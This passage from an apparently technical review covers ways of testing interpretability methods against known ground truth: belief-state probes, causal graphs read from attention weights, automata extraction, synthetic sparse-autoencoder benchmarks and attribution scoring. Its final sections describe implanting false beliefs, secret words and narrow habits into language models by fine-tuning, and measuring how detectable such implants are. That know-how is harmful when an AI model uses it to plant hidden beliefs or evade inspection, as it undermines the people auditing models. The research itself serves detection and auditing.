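Later work extends the belief-state approach to other settings. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) turns the Mess3 experiment into a scaling study, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies the approach to interacting agents. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) move furthest from small networks in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They did no training, and instead gave six open language models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. The models had to work out each process from the string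 alone, and their predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

Linear probes on the later part of each string recovered the beliefs, with the best layer explaining 83% to 99% of the variance. For two of the four families of processes, the activations gave better estimates of the beliefs than the exact next-letter probabilities did. A third family gave mixed results, and the comparison is impossible for the fourth, Mess3. Some of the accuracy again had a simpler source, since in all but one family, probes could still recover much of the belief that the full process would assign to the recent letters when the models read strings of independent letters.

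Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten positions with one from a different string. The models' predictions moved towards those that fit the new belief, and inserting a random belief did not do this. However, the new belief also changes the next-letter probabilities, which may account for the shift. The team also changed the belief while keeping those probabilities fixed, and the change carried through to later layers. They could not establish whether the information in the belief beyond the next-letter probabilities affects predictions further ahead.

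### Causal graphs in the weights

A belief exists only while the network reads a string, but a network can permanently store the structure planted in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024). The structure is a graph in which an arrow from position 2 to position 4, for example, means that the fourth token depends on the second. Every sequence follows the same graph but has its own random table π, which sets the probability of each token given its parent token. The last token is random, and the network must predict what would follow it according to π.

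Suppose the graph links tokens in pairs, the sequence contains the pairs a–c, b–b, a–c and a–b, and the last token is a. Three of the pairs begin with a, and two of those end in c, so the best simple estimate is that the next token is c with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. A transformer can calculate this with two layers of attention. In the first layer, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's token. In the second, the last position attends to every position whose parent's token matches the last token, and averages the tokens at those positions.

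Nichani and colleagues proved that training finds this solution in a simplified network,

*f* = *X*ᵀ *S*( *S*(*A*₁) *X* *A*₂ᵀ *x* ).

Each row of *X* marks the token at one position, *x* marks the last token, and *S* turns scores into attention weights that sum to 1. *S*(*A*₁)*X* collects the parents' tokens, *A*₂ compares them with the last token, and the remaining steps average the matching positions. Training changes only the matrices *A*₁ and *A*₂.

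According to the theorem, the trained first layer gives each position's parent an attention weight of at least 1 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, where *T* is the sequence length. *S*(*A*₁) thus approaches the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever one position depends on another. Positions without a parent spread their attention evenly.

The reason is that the first layer's training signal measures how much one token reveals about another. Early in training, the score that position *i* gives to position *j* grows in line with

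*g*(*i*, *j*) = E[ Σ π(*s*′|*s*) / μ(*s*′) · P(*sⱼ* = *s*, *sᵢ* = *s*′) ] − 1,

where μ(*s*′) is the long-run frequency of token *s*′. For example, take a chain of three positions and two equally common letters, where each position copies the one before it with probability 0.9. The third position's signal is 0.64 for its parent and 0.512 for its grandparent. Information weakens at each step along a chain, so the parent's score grows fastest and eventually takes nearly all the attention.

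The proof needs several simplifications:

- Each position has at most one parent.
- The network has no layers other than attention, and each attention layer adds its output as new columns instead of mixing it into the existing numbers.
- The researchers fix most of the weights in advance, following a pattern that they had seen in trained networks.
- They train *A*₁ first and *A*₂ afterwards, on the average loss over all possible sequences.
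- The tables treat all tokens alike on average and give every transition a minimum probability, and the sequences are long.

Experiments support the result under weaker conditions. When Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of two-layer networks without fixing the pattern, the same block of the first layer still converged to the adjacency matrix. With two or three parents per position and as many attention heads, each head learned one set of parents, though they have no proof for that case.

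This recovery is unusually direct, because an analyst can read the graph from the weights without a probe. But the task makes it easier, since tokens depend only on earlier tokens and the order of the text therefore gives the direction of every arrow. The simplified network also has only one place to store the graph. The bracket networks showed that ordinary transformers can behave differently even when they have identical values in any one weight matrix.

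Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, object that the experiment's design makes the network's attention coincide with the true causes, since both follow positions in the text. In natural text, what comes next often depends on something unstated, and earlier words at varying positions are only evidence for it. They therefore planted a hidden common cause. Each group of three tokens gives the values, plus or minus, of a cause *X* and two effects, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, in random order. Each effect matches the cause with probability *p*. The training data mix three contexts with separate vocabularies and values of *p* of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

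An ideal observer who sees only the effects infers the cause by adding up the evidence from each effect. Each one adds log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the log odds that the cause has the same sign. When *p* is 0.8, one plus gives odds of 4 to 1 that the cause is plus. Two pluses give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%, and a plus and a minus cancel out.

In one context, the researchers never trained the network on the cause when it came after both effects. The network could still learn from the other contexts how to combine two effects. The researchers trained 45 networks of 4,051 parameters each. The error on the withheld predictions was about ten times the overall error, but far below a random baseline's.

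Mohammadpour and Franke then examined the model's internals. In all three contexts, the token vectors separate the cause from its effects along one direction and plus from minus along another. The vectors for plus and minus are furthest apart in the context with the strongest link between cause and effect. The attention layers produce a number for the direction of the evidence, and a final rescaling step turns it into an approximate probability. When they changed these internal quantities, the predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires. The result is therefore more than a correlation found with a probe, although the graph has only three variables and is the same in every context.

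### Extracting a state machine

Some planted processes involve no chance. A deterministic finite automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads a string, then accepts or rejects it. For example, a two-state machine can check whether a string has an even number of 1s by switching state at every 1. The languages that such machines can recognise are called regular.

The L* algorithm is a standard method for finding an unknown machine. It tests whether the machine accepts particular strings and groups together those that behave alike under every continuation tried so far. For the even-number language, "1" and "111" belong in one group, and the empty string and "11" in another. L* then constructs a candidate machine and requests a string that the candidate classifies wrongly, repeating the process until there are none.

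A transformer has no state that changes with each symbol, because it processes the whole string at once. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, therefore used a recurrent network as an intermediate step. They trained BERT, a type of transformer, to classify strings by whether they belong to a language, then trained the recurrent network to give the same answers and end in the same activations. They ran a version of L* on the recurrent network to extract an automaton, which they scored by agreement, the share of test strings on which it gives the same answer as the transformer.

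| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's agreement with the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Strings without 000 | 100% | 100% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 75.7% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 76.0% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 69.1% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 5 | 51.4% | 72.2% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 99.6% |

The Tomita languages are a standard set of small test languages. Extraction was perfect wherever the transformer had learned the language perfectly. The transformers did not learn the languages that require keeping a running remainder through the whole string, such as binary numbers divisible by 3 or 5. Divisibility by 4 depends only on the last two binary digits.

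For those languages, Zhang and colleagues treat agreement of around 70% as a sign that the machine has captured some of what the transformer learned, because it is well above 50%. But they balanced the test strings by the correct answer, not by the transformer's answer, so a fair baseline would be the agreement reached by a machine that always gives the transformer's most common answer.

On parity, the transformer did no better than guessing, and the intermediate recurrent network agreed with it on only 49.9% of strings. The extracted machine agreed with the transformer on 99.6%, so it could not have been a faithful copy of the recurrent network. One possible explanation is that the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer and the extracted machine did too.

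For the languages that the transformers failed to learn, the extracted machines had around 30 states, while the correct machines had fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues think this shows that the transformers memorised long patterns. But a machine that disagrees with a network on a quarter of strings is weak evidence about how the network works.

### Nested grammars and categories

Natural languages can place phrases inside phrases. Context-free grammars describe this with rules that refer to themselves, such as "a valid string is empty, or an opening bracket, a valid string, a closing bracket and another valid string". No finite machine can recognise all correctly nested strings, because it would need a new state for each level of nesting. Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov process can describe matched brackets only with an infinite chain of states. Tests based on finite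 machines must therefore limit the depth of nesting.

Zhang and colleagues included two such languages, with 0 as the opening bracket and 1 as the closing one. The machine agreed with the transformer on 99.0% of strings with at most two levels of nesting, and on 95.4% with at most four. The paper reports that the four-level machine is exactly right for the language, but the transformer made mistakes on 4.4% of strings, which accounts for nearly all the disagreement. The extraction therefore recovered the task's rule but missed the transformer's errors.

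A network can also contain a correct but simplified version of the grammar. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses a planted grammar without recursion, in which every sentence has a word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. The last three categories split into subcategories that must match, and P and Q split again. For example, a P word from one of the four smallest groups can precede only the Q words of its own group.

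The researchers saved the network 150 times during training and examined the vectors for the P and Q words. By step 24,000, the vectors separated P from Q but showed no finer groups. The middle groups appeared by step 69,000 and the smallest by step 134,000. The network learned the broad rules before their restrictions, so an analyst who reported only the broad categories at step 24,000 would have described it correctly.

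### Checking whether outputs fit one state machine

Analysts can also use outputs alone to test whether a model has learned the right states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show why it is not enough to check that the model's next symbols are valid. In a version of Connect Four where players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, any column that is not full is a legal move. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

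Their two tests compare longer continuations. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states and the continuations that should be valid after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after the first but not the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every symbol in it a probability above 1%.

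They applied the tests to taxi routes in Manhattan, represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. The models had up to 1.5 billion parameters.

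| | Shortest routes | Altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid next turns | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction: recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting point and destination, and a probe could usually read the taxi's location from its activations. But its outputs were not consistent with any single map. Random detours at 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. Training only on efficient routes may partly explain these failures.

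Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just occasional slips.

The compression test is strict, so its scores need careful interpretation. If a model gives a turn a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another, the 1% threshold counts this as a disagreement, although the model behaves almost identically in both cases. The random-walk model failed the compression test for half of the states but still handled frequent detours well, completing 74% of routes when three turns in four were random. The distinction scores were a better predictor of how well it handled detours.

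The researchers also gave eight language models from 2023 and 2024 puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21 because it often accepted different further statements after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. Such models can be sensitive to wording, so a low score may partly reflect how the clues were phrased.

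## Synthetic data with known features

In a board game, researchers know the position but not how the network stores it. If an autoencoder scores badly on the board, the autoencoder may have failed, or the network may not store each square as a separate feature. Some researchers avoid this uncertainty by leaving out the network. They make a list of *N* features, give each one a direction, and generate the activation vectors themselves:

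**a** = *c*₁**d**₁ + *c*₂**d**₂ + … + *c*_N**d**_N.

Here **d**ᵢ is the unit-length direction of feature *i*, and *c*ᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. Most of the *c*ᵢ are zero in any one vector. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on millions of these vectors and compare its dictionary with the true directions. Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that real activations also have this form, so the test uses exactly the kind of data they are meant for.

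### Three features in two dimensions

Many researchers think that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. The directions then have to overlap. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

**d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (−½, √3/2), **d**₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, and set negative results to zero. In the table, every active feature has strength 1.

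| Features on | Activation vector | Dot products | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When the active features have equal strength, one is read correctly, two are each read at half their strength, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. The vector (1, 0) is also ambiguous, because it could come from feature 1 at strength 1, or from feature 1 at strength 2 with features 2 and 3 at strength 1. A sparse autoencoder favors the explanation with one active feature, which is right only if the features are sparse.

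In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied superposition with small networks of the form

*x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*),

which squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and try to rebuild it. If the columns of *W* are the three directions above and *b* is zero, this formula produces the readings in the table.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a linear probe cannot always read features that are stored as directions. Its example has a million features, with 100 on at once. Ignoring constant factors, a method that searches for the best sparse explanation of each vector needs about 920 dimensions, while a linear probe needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has around 4,000 dimensions.

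### Scoring a learned dictionary

The first score compares directions by cosine similarity. Researchers pair each learned feature with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity (ignoring signs), and report the average over the pairs, called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

The second score, F1, measures whether each learned feature is on at the right times. It combines precision and recall as it did for the board-game autoencoders, but with true features in place of board properties.

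In an invented example, three features, A, B and C, have perpendicular directions. Among 100 vectors, A is on in 40, B in 20 and C in 20, and A and B are on together in 10. An autoencoder with room for only two features learns one that points along 0.8**A** + 0.6**B** and is on in all 50 vectors that contain A or B. The other points exactly along C but is on in only 15 of the 20 vectors that contain C.

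| Learned feature | Paired with | Cosine | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.80 | 40/50 = 0.80 | 40/40 = 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Second | C | 1.00 | 15/15 = 1.00 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

These scores look good even though the autoencoder has no separate feature for B. The averages cover only the pairs, so an autoencoder with fewer features than the true list can get a perfect score while missing most of the list.

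The number of dimensions also affects what counts as a good cosine similarity. With three features in two dimensions, any direction has a similarity of at least 0.87 with one of them. In the 768-dimensional benchmark below, a random direction would have a similarity of only about 0.15 with the closest of 16,384 features.

### A larger benchmark

Early synthetic tests of autoencoders were small, often with fewer than ten independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built one with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and tried to copy several properties that they expect in language models:

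- Some features are much more common than others. The most common is on in about 40% of vectors and the rarest in 0.05%, with 34 on at once on average.
- Some depend on others. A feature for golden retrievers, for example, could be on only when the feature for dogs is, and the features for dogs and birds could not both be on. Such family trees contain 10,880 of the features.
- Some tend to be on together for no structural reason.
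- Directions overlap. A feature's similarity with its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is what a billion features would produce in Gemma-2-2B.

They trained five designs of autoencoder, each with 4,096 features, on 200 million vectors. The standard design penalises the total strength of the active features. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct the vectors with its first 128 features alone, then with the first 512, and so on. Matching Pursuit picks the feature that best matches the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what remains.

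None of the designs recovered the features perfectly, at any level of sparsity. Matryoshka did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, although it reconstructed the vectors poorly. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the vectors contained the information. (The rough formula for linear probes suggests that they would need about 2,000 dimensions here, so the constant factors it ignores evidently matter.)

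Matching Pursuit gave the best reconstructions but poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between directions, its reconstructions improved while its F1 and cosine scores fell, so it was fitting the overlap without finding the features. On a real model, an analyst comparing designs by reconstruction error would have picked Matching Pursuit.

An autoencoder with 4,096 features could not have recovered all 16,384, but even the features it did learn were imperfect. In a follow-up, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on the benchmark, and their average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Having too few features may explain part of this, because an autoencoder can reduce its error by mixing several true features into one, like the first feature in the invented example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately kept the autoencoders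 narrow because they expect language models to have more features than any autoencoder trained on them.

### Autoencoders with enough room

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each autoencoder also had 3,200 features and was given the correct average number of active ones, 20. When all the features in the data were equally common, BatchTopK found only 3 of them (counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match), and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also found almost none. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, found 99.9%, so the task was solvable.

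They then made some features much more common than others, as in real models. TopK's share of recovered features fell to 43%, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all among the most common. All four designs still explained 71% of the variance in the vectors. However, 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions overlap much more than those in SynthSAEBench. A feature's similarity with its closest neighbour would be about 0.36, so recovering features may be harder in this test than in real activations.

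Rare features are hard to learn because an autoencoder gets few chances to correct them. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that the average size of the training update for a feature that does not overlap with others is proportional to how often the feature is on. The most common feature in SynthSAEBench is on 800 times as often as the rarest.

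A second possible problem is the encoder, which decides in a single step which features are on. Most designs compute one weighted sum per feature. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, when directions overlap, no such sum can give the exact probability that a feature is on. In their analogy, a lawn could be wet from rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the roof is no direct evidence about the sprinkler. A single weighted sum cannot adjust for competing explanations in this way.

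Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much the encoder matters by replacing it with a slower search for the best sparse explanation of each vector. The search recovered the features almost perfectly when it used the true directions, even in combinations missing from the training data, but it fell short when it used the directions the autoencoder had learned. The main problem was therefore the learned dictionary, which a better encoder alone would not have fixed.

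Vafaii and colleagues propose a method that changes both parts by searching for an explanation of each vector and rescaling the updates so that rare features learn faster. With 16,384 learned features on SynthSAEBench, it beat every design they compared it with on cosine, F1, and F1 for the rarest quarter of the features. They had turned off the benchmark setting that makes a feature's strength depend on its parent's strength, which probably helps a method that treats each feature as simply on or off.

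The new method also did better on activations from Gemma-2-2B. In a test of whether editing features changes one fact about something without changing others, it scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for the best autoencoder trained on the same amount of data. It took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

### What a synthetic failure means for real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that an autoencoder that fails on data built to satisfy its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real language model. This is a good reply to people who say autoencoders fail because real models store concepts in a way the autoencoders don't assume. But the argument holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations, and nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how often they are active.

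Success on synthetic data would not show that real models store features as sparse sums of directions, because the researchers built that structure into the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some real concepts may not be single directions and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They also find several patterns that appear with real models, such as Matryoshka's good features and poor reconstructions. These similarities make the benchmark more credible, although different structures could produce the same patterns.

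Researchers can also use synthetic data to check the scores they rely on for real models, whose true features are unknown. To compute one such score, spurious correlation removal, they train a probe on examples where two concepts always occur together, then measure how much of the resulting bias disappears when they switch off the learned features linked to the unwanted concept. Chanin added a perfect autoencoder, built from the true directions, to his comparison, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features switched off, better autoencoders tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. How well concepts could be classified from a few learned features was a much better guide to the true cosine score.

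Korznikov and colleagues found a related problem on real activations. They froze parts of autoencoders, such as the feature directions, at random values and compared them with fully trained ones. One test measures how well a language model can predict when a feature is on from a description written by another language model. The partly frozen versions scored 0.87 on it and the trained ones 0.90. On causal editing, the partly frozen versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's features.

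### Decomposing weights

Autoencoders describe activations, but other methods decompose a network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms because training encodes the mechanisms there.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents attribution-based parameter decomposition, which learns a set of components that add up to the network's original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for each input. In the three-feature network above, the natural components each keep one column of *W* and set the other two to zero. When only feature 1 is on, the full network computes ReLU(1, −½, −½) = (1, 0, 0), and the first component alone gives the same output.

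The paper tests the method on three toy networks: one like this, one that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and one that spreads its mechanisms across layers. In each case the method found the expected components with small errors. But these networks learned their weights from training, so the researchers had to infer the expected components from the task. The paper calls the components of the first network "reasonable candidates" for the true mechanisms. This is weaker evidence than a match with a mechanism that someone wrote into the weights.

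*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that this method takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings. The paper's replacement uses simpler pieces and learns how much each one matters for a given input. It identified the mechanisms of toy networks more accurately and worked on slightly larger ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) develops a version for language models. The true mechanisms of those models aren't known, so the evidence for its components comes from properties such as adding up to the original weights.

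### Scoring attribution methods

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* tests nine of them on synthetic inputs: silhouettes of birds, the birds' outlines converted to time series, and rows of three numbers. The researchers train a classifier *f* on each kind of input and define the true importance of a part as the change in the output when they alter it:

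*g* = *f*(input) − *f*(input with the part altered).

For the birds, they remove a part such as the wings, and for the rows of numbers, they lower one number by a hundredth. The true importance scores therefore describe what the classifier does, so they are still defined when it makes mistakes, as the time series classifier often did. The table shows how closely the scores from six of the methods matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

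| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Rows of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |

No method closely matched the true importances on silhouettes or time series. The gradient's near-perfect score on rows of numbers comes mostly from how true importance is defined. Lowering a number by a hundredth changes the output by about a hundredth of the gradient, so the "true" importance is nearly the same as the gradient.

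Integrated gradients measures how much each input number contributes to the output compared with an input of all zeros. Suppose a model computes 0.5*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ and receives *x*₁ = 0.2 and *x*₂ = 0.8. The gradients are 0.5 and 0.25, so *x*₁ matters more for a small change. Compared with zero, *x*₁ contributes 0.1 and *x*₂ contributes 0.2, so *x*₂ matters more. Both answers are correct, but a benchmark that defines importance by small changes would mark the integrated gradients answer wrong.

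## Facts and habits implanted in language models by fine-tuning

Synthetic vectors have known features but don't come from a model. To test interpretability tools on a working language model, researchers usually take one that is already trained and fine-tune it (train it further) until it has learned a chosen false fact or habit. They know what they added but much less about what else the fine-tuning changed, and these side effects can determine how well a tool scores.

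### Ways of implanting

Synthetic document fine-tuning implants a fact by training a model on text that takes the fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) starts from a description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model proposes types of documents, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes and revises many documents of each type. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a fixed marker. When trained without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions.

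Transcript distillation trains the model on conversations in which the answers display the habit, such as answers about a war that mention submarines. Preference training, usually by direct preference optimisation (DPO), gives the model two answers to each question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. If the two answers differ only in a mention of submarines, training on them can reward only that mention.

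In all three methods, developers give a finished model a small amount of data about one topic. A habit that arises by accident would more likely come from a small part of a large and varied training set. Szablewski and colleagues imitated this by repeating the preference-training stage of OLMo2-1B, a small model whose training data are public, with less than 2.5% of the 378,301 answer pairs altered or added. They call this integrated training. To implant the taste for Italian food, they rewrote preferred answers to existing questions about food. By contrast, one of their cake models acquired its false beliefs from only 960 synthetic documents.

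A cheaper way to dilute the planted data is to mix unrelated text or conversations into the fine-tuning set.

### Checking that the implant took

The simplest check is to count how often the model shows the habit, both where it should and where it shouldn't. Szablewski and colleagues used 435 prompts on each habit's topic and 1,000 general ones. The original OLMo model already mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its answers on military topics, so if a trained model does so in 75%, training has raised the rate by only about 54 percentage points. On general prompts, the trained models showed their habits in only 0.14% of answers on average.

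A false belief takes more checking, because a model may repeat a claim without relying on it. Slocum and colleagues call a belief deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it under challenge, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. For example, they taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on baking temperature only indirectly, through how long the ovens last. To challenge a belief, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, or had a second model argue against the belief for four turns.

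One study compared three ways of giving models false facts: document fine-tuning, a persuasive system prompt, and an editing method that changes the weights for one short claim at a time. Editing performed poorly throughout. Models with the prompt used the false facts in related tasks about as readily as fine-tuned models did, but they often dropped them when challenged, while fine-tuned models usually kept them.

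The plausibility of the implanted claim made a large difference. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Implanted beliefs that contradict basic knowledge also remained distinguishable from true ones inside the model. By contrast, the original model already leaned towards invented news from after its training data ended, because the true events were surprising. A fine-tuned model's agreement with that news is therefore weak evidence of an implant.

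Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief in the activations. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer to show which tokens they correspond to. The Jacobian lens first applies a linear approximation of the layers in between. Sutradhar and Roger counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output for the middle layers while the model answered. In a model fine-tuned on documents about one false fact, these words were rare for that fact but common for other false facts.

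To avoid a new fine-tuning run for every fact, researchers trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by the relevant fact, and then put a new fact in the prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. To raise such rates further, the researchers rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. They warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, because a model can learn to stop citing the prompt without coming to believe the fact. Even with this extra training, the model's beliefs held up less well under challenge than those implanted by a separate fine-tuning run for each fact.

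Fine-tuning can also implant a secret. Cywiński and colleagues trained "Taboo" models to give hints about a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "gold", without revealing it. Useful hints are evidence that the model has the word available, so an analyst who cannot recover it from the activations has missed something the model uses. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that these models readily reveal that they are playing a guessing game, so analysts can learn part of what they need to discover by asking.

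### Traces of narrow training

Minder and colleagues' main finding is that training on one topic changes a model's activations even on text about something else. They ran 33 fine-tuned models and the corresponding original models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions *j*, they took the activations in the middle layer and computed

δⱼ = average of ( *h*ⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(original) ).

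Changes that depend on the particular text mostly average out. What remains is whatever the fine-tuned model adds regardless of the text.

They turned δ into words in three ways. The first was the logit lens. The second, Patchscope, inserts δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens, and records which token the model outputs. Depending on the kind of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens from Patchscope related to the training topic. The third was steering, which adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the model answers unrelated requests. When they steered a model fine-tuned to show a fondness for cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

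An agent based on GPT-5 then used these readings to try to work out what each model had been trained to do. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of δ, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Readings of δ, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No readings, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent did much better with the readings, but the two columns measure different things. For a model with false beliefs, naming the topic is enough for a 2, and higher grades require identifying specific false claims. The readings nearly always revealed what the training data were about, but much less often what the model had learned from them. For example, an analyst might learn that the data concerned baking without finding the false claim about 450°F.

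Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns cakes, the model can predict them better by always leaning towards cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the original model's value:

*h̃* = *Ph*(original) + (*I* − *P*)*h*(fine-tuned), where *P* = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary web text, two improved, as expected if they had overfit. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse, but its activations had shifted so much during fine-tuning that restoring the original values along any direction disrupted it.

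Mixing in unrelated data weakened the trace, as expected. The team kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 web texts. Adding 4,000 web texts reduced the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. However, all three models also adopted the false facts less fully as the share of web text grew, with the largest drop in Llama 3.2 1B. The trace may therefore have weakened partly because the facts were less firmly implanted. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace.

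### The same habit from seven training methods

A July 2026 study by Szablewski and colleagues avoids much of this problem by matching how often each model shows its habit. They trained OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B to have each of the three habits in seven ways. One was integrated preference training, and the other six were later fine-tuning on preference pairs, transcripts or documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Of the study's 61 models, 42 cover these combinations, 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the data in a different order, and five repeat submarine models with newly generated data.

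They tried to read the models with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, each using the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. The table gives logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models. The score is the total probability on habit-related words among the top 100 tokens, averaged over positions in ordinary conversations.

| Training method | Mentions submarines on military topics | Logit-lens score, last layer |
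|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs only | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Transcripts only | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The models behave almost alike, but the highest score is twenty times the lowest, and their ranking changes with the habit. Among the cake models, those trained on documents scored highest on the logit lens, at about 0.02, while those trained on transcripts scored below 0.001.

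Integrated training was the most consistent exception. Models trained this way were the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering for nearly every habit, on both base models. The logit lens results for the Italian food models did not follow this pattern.

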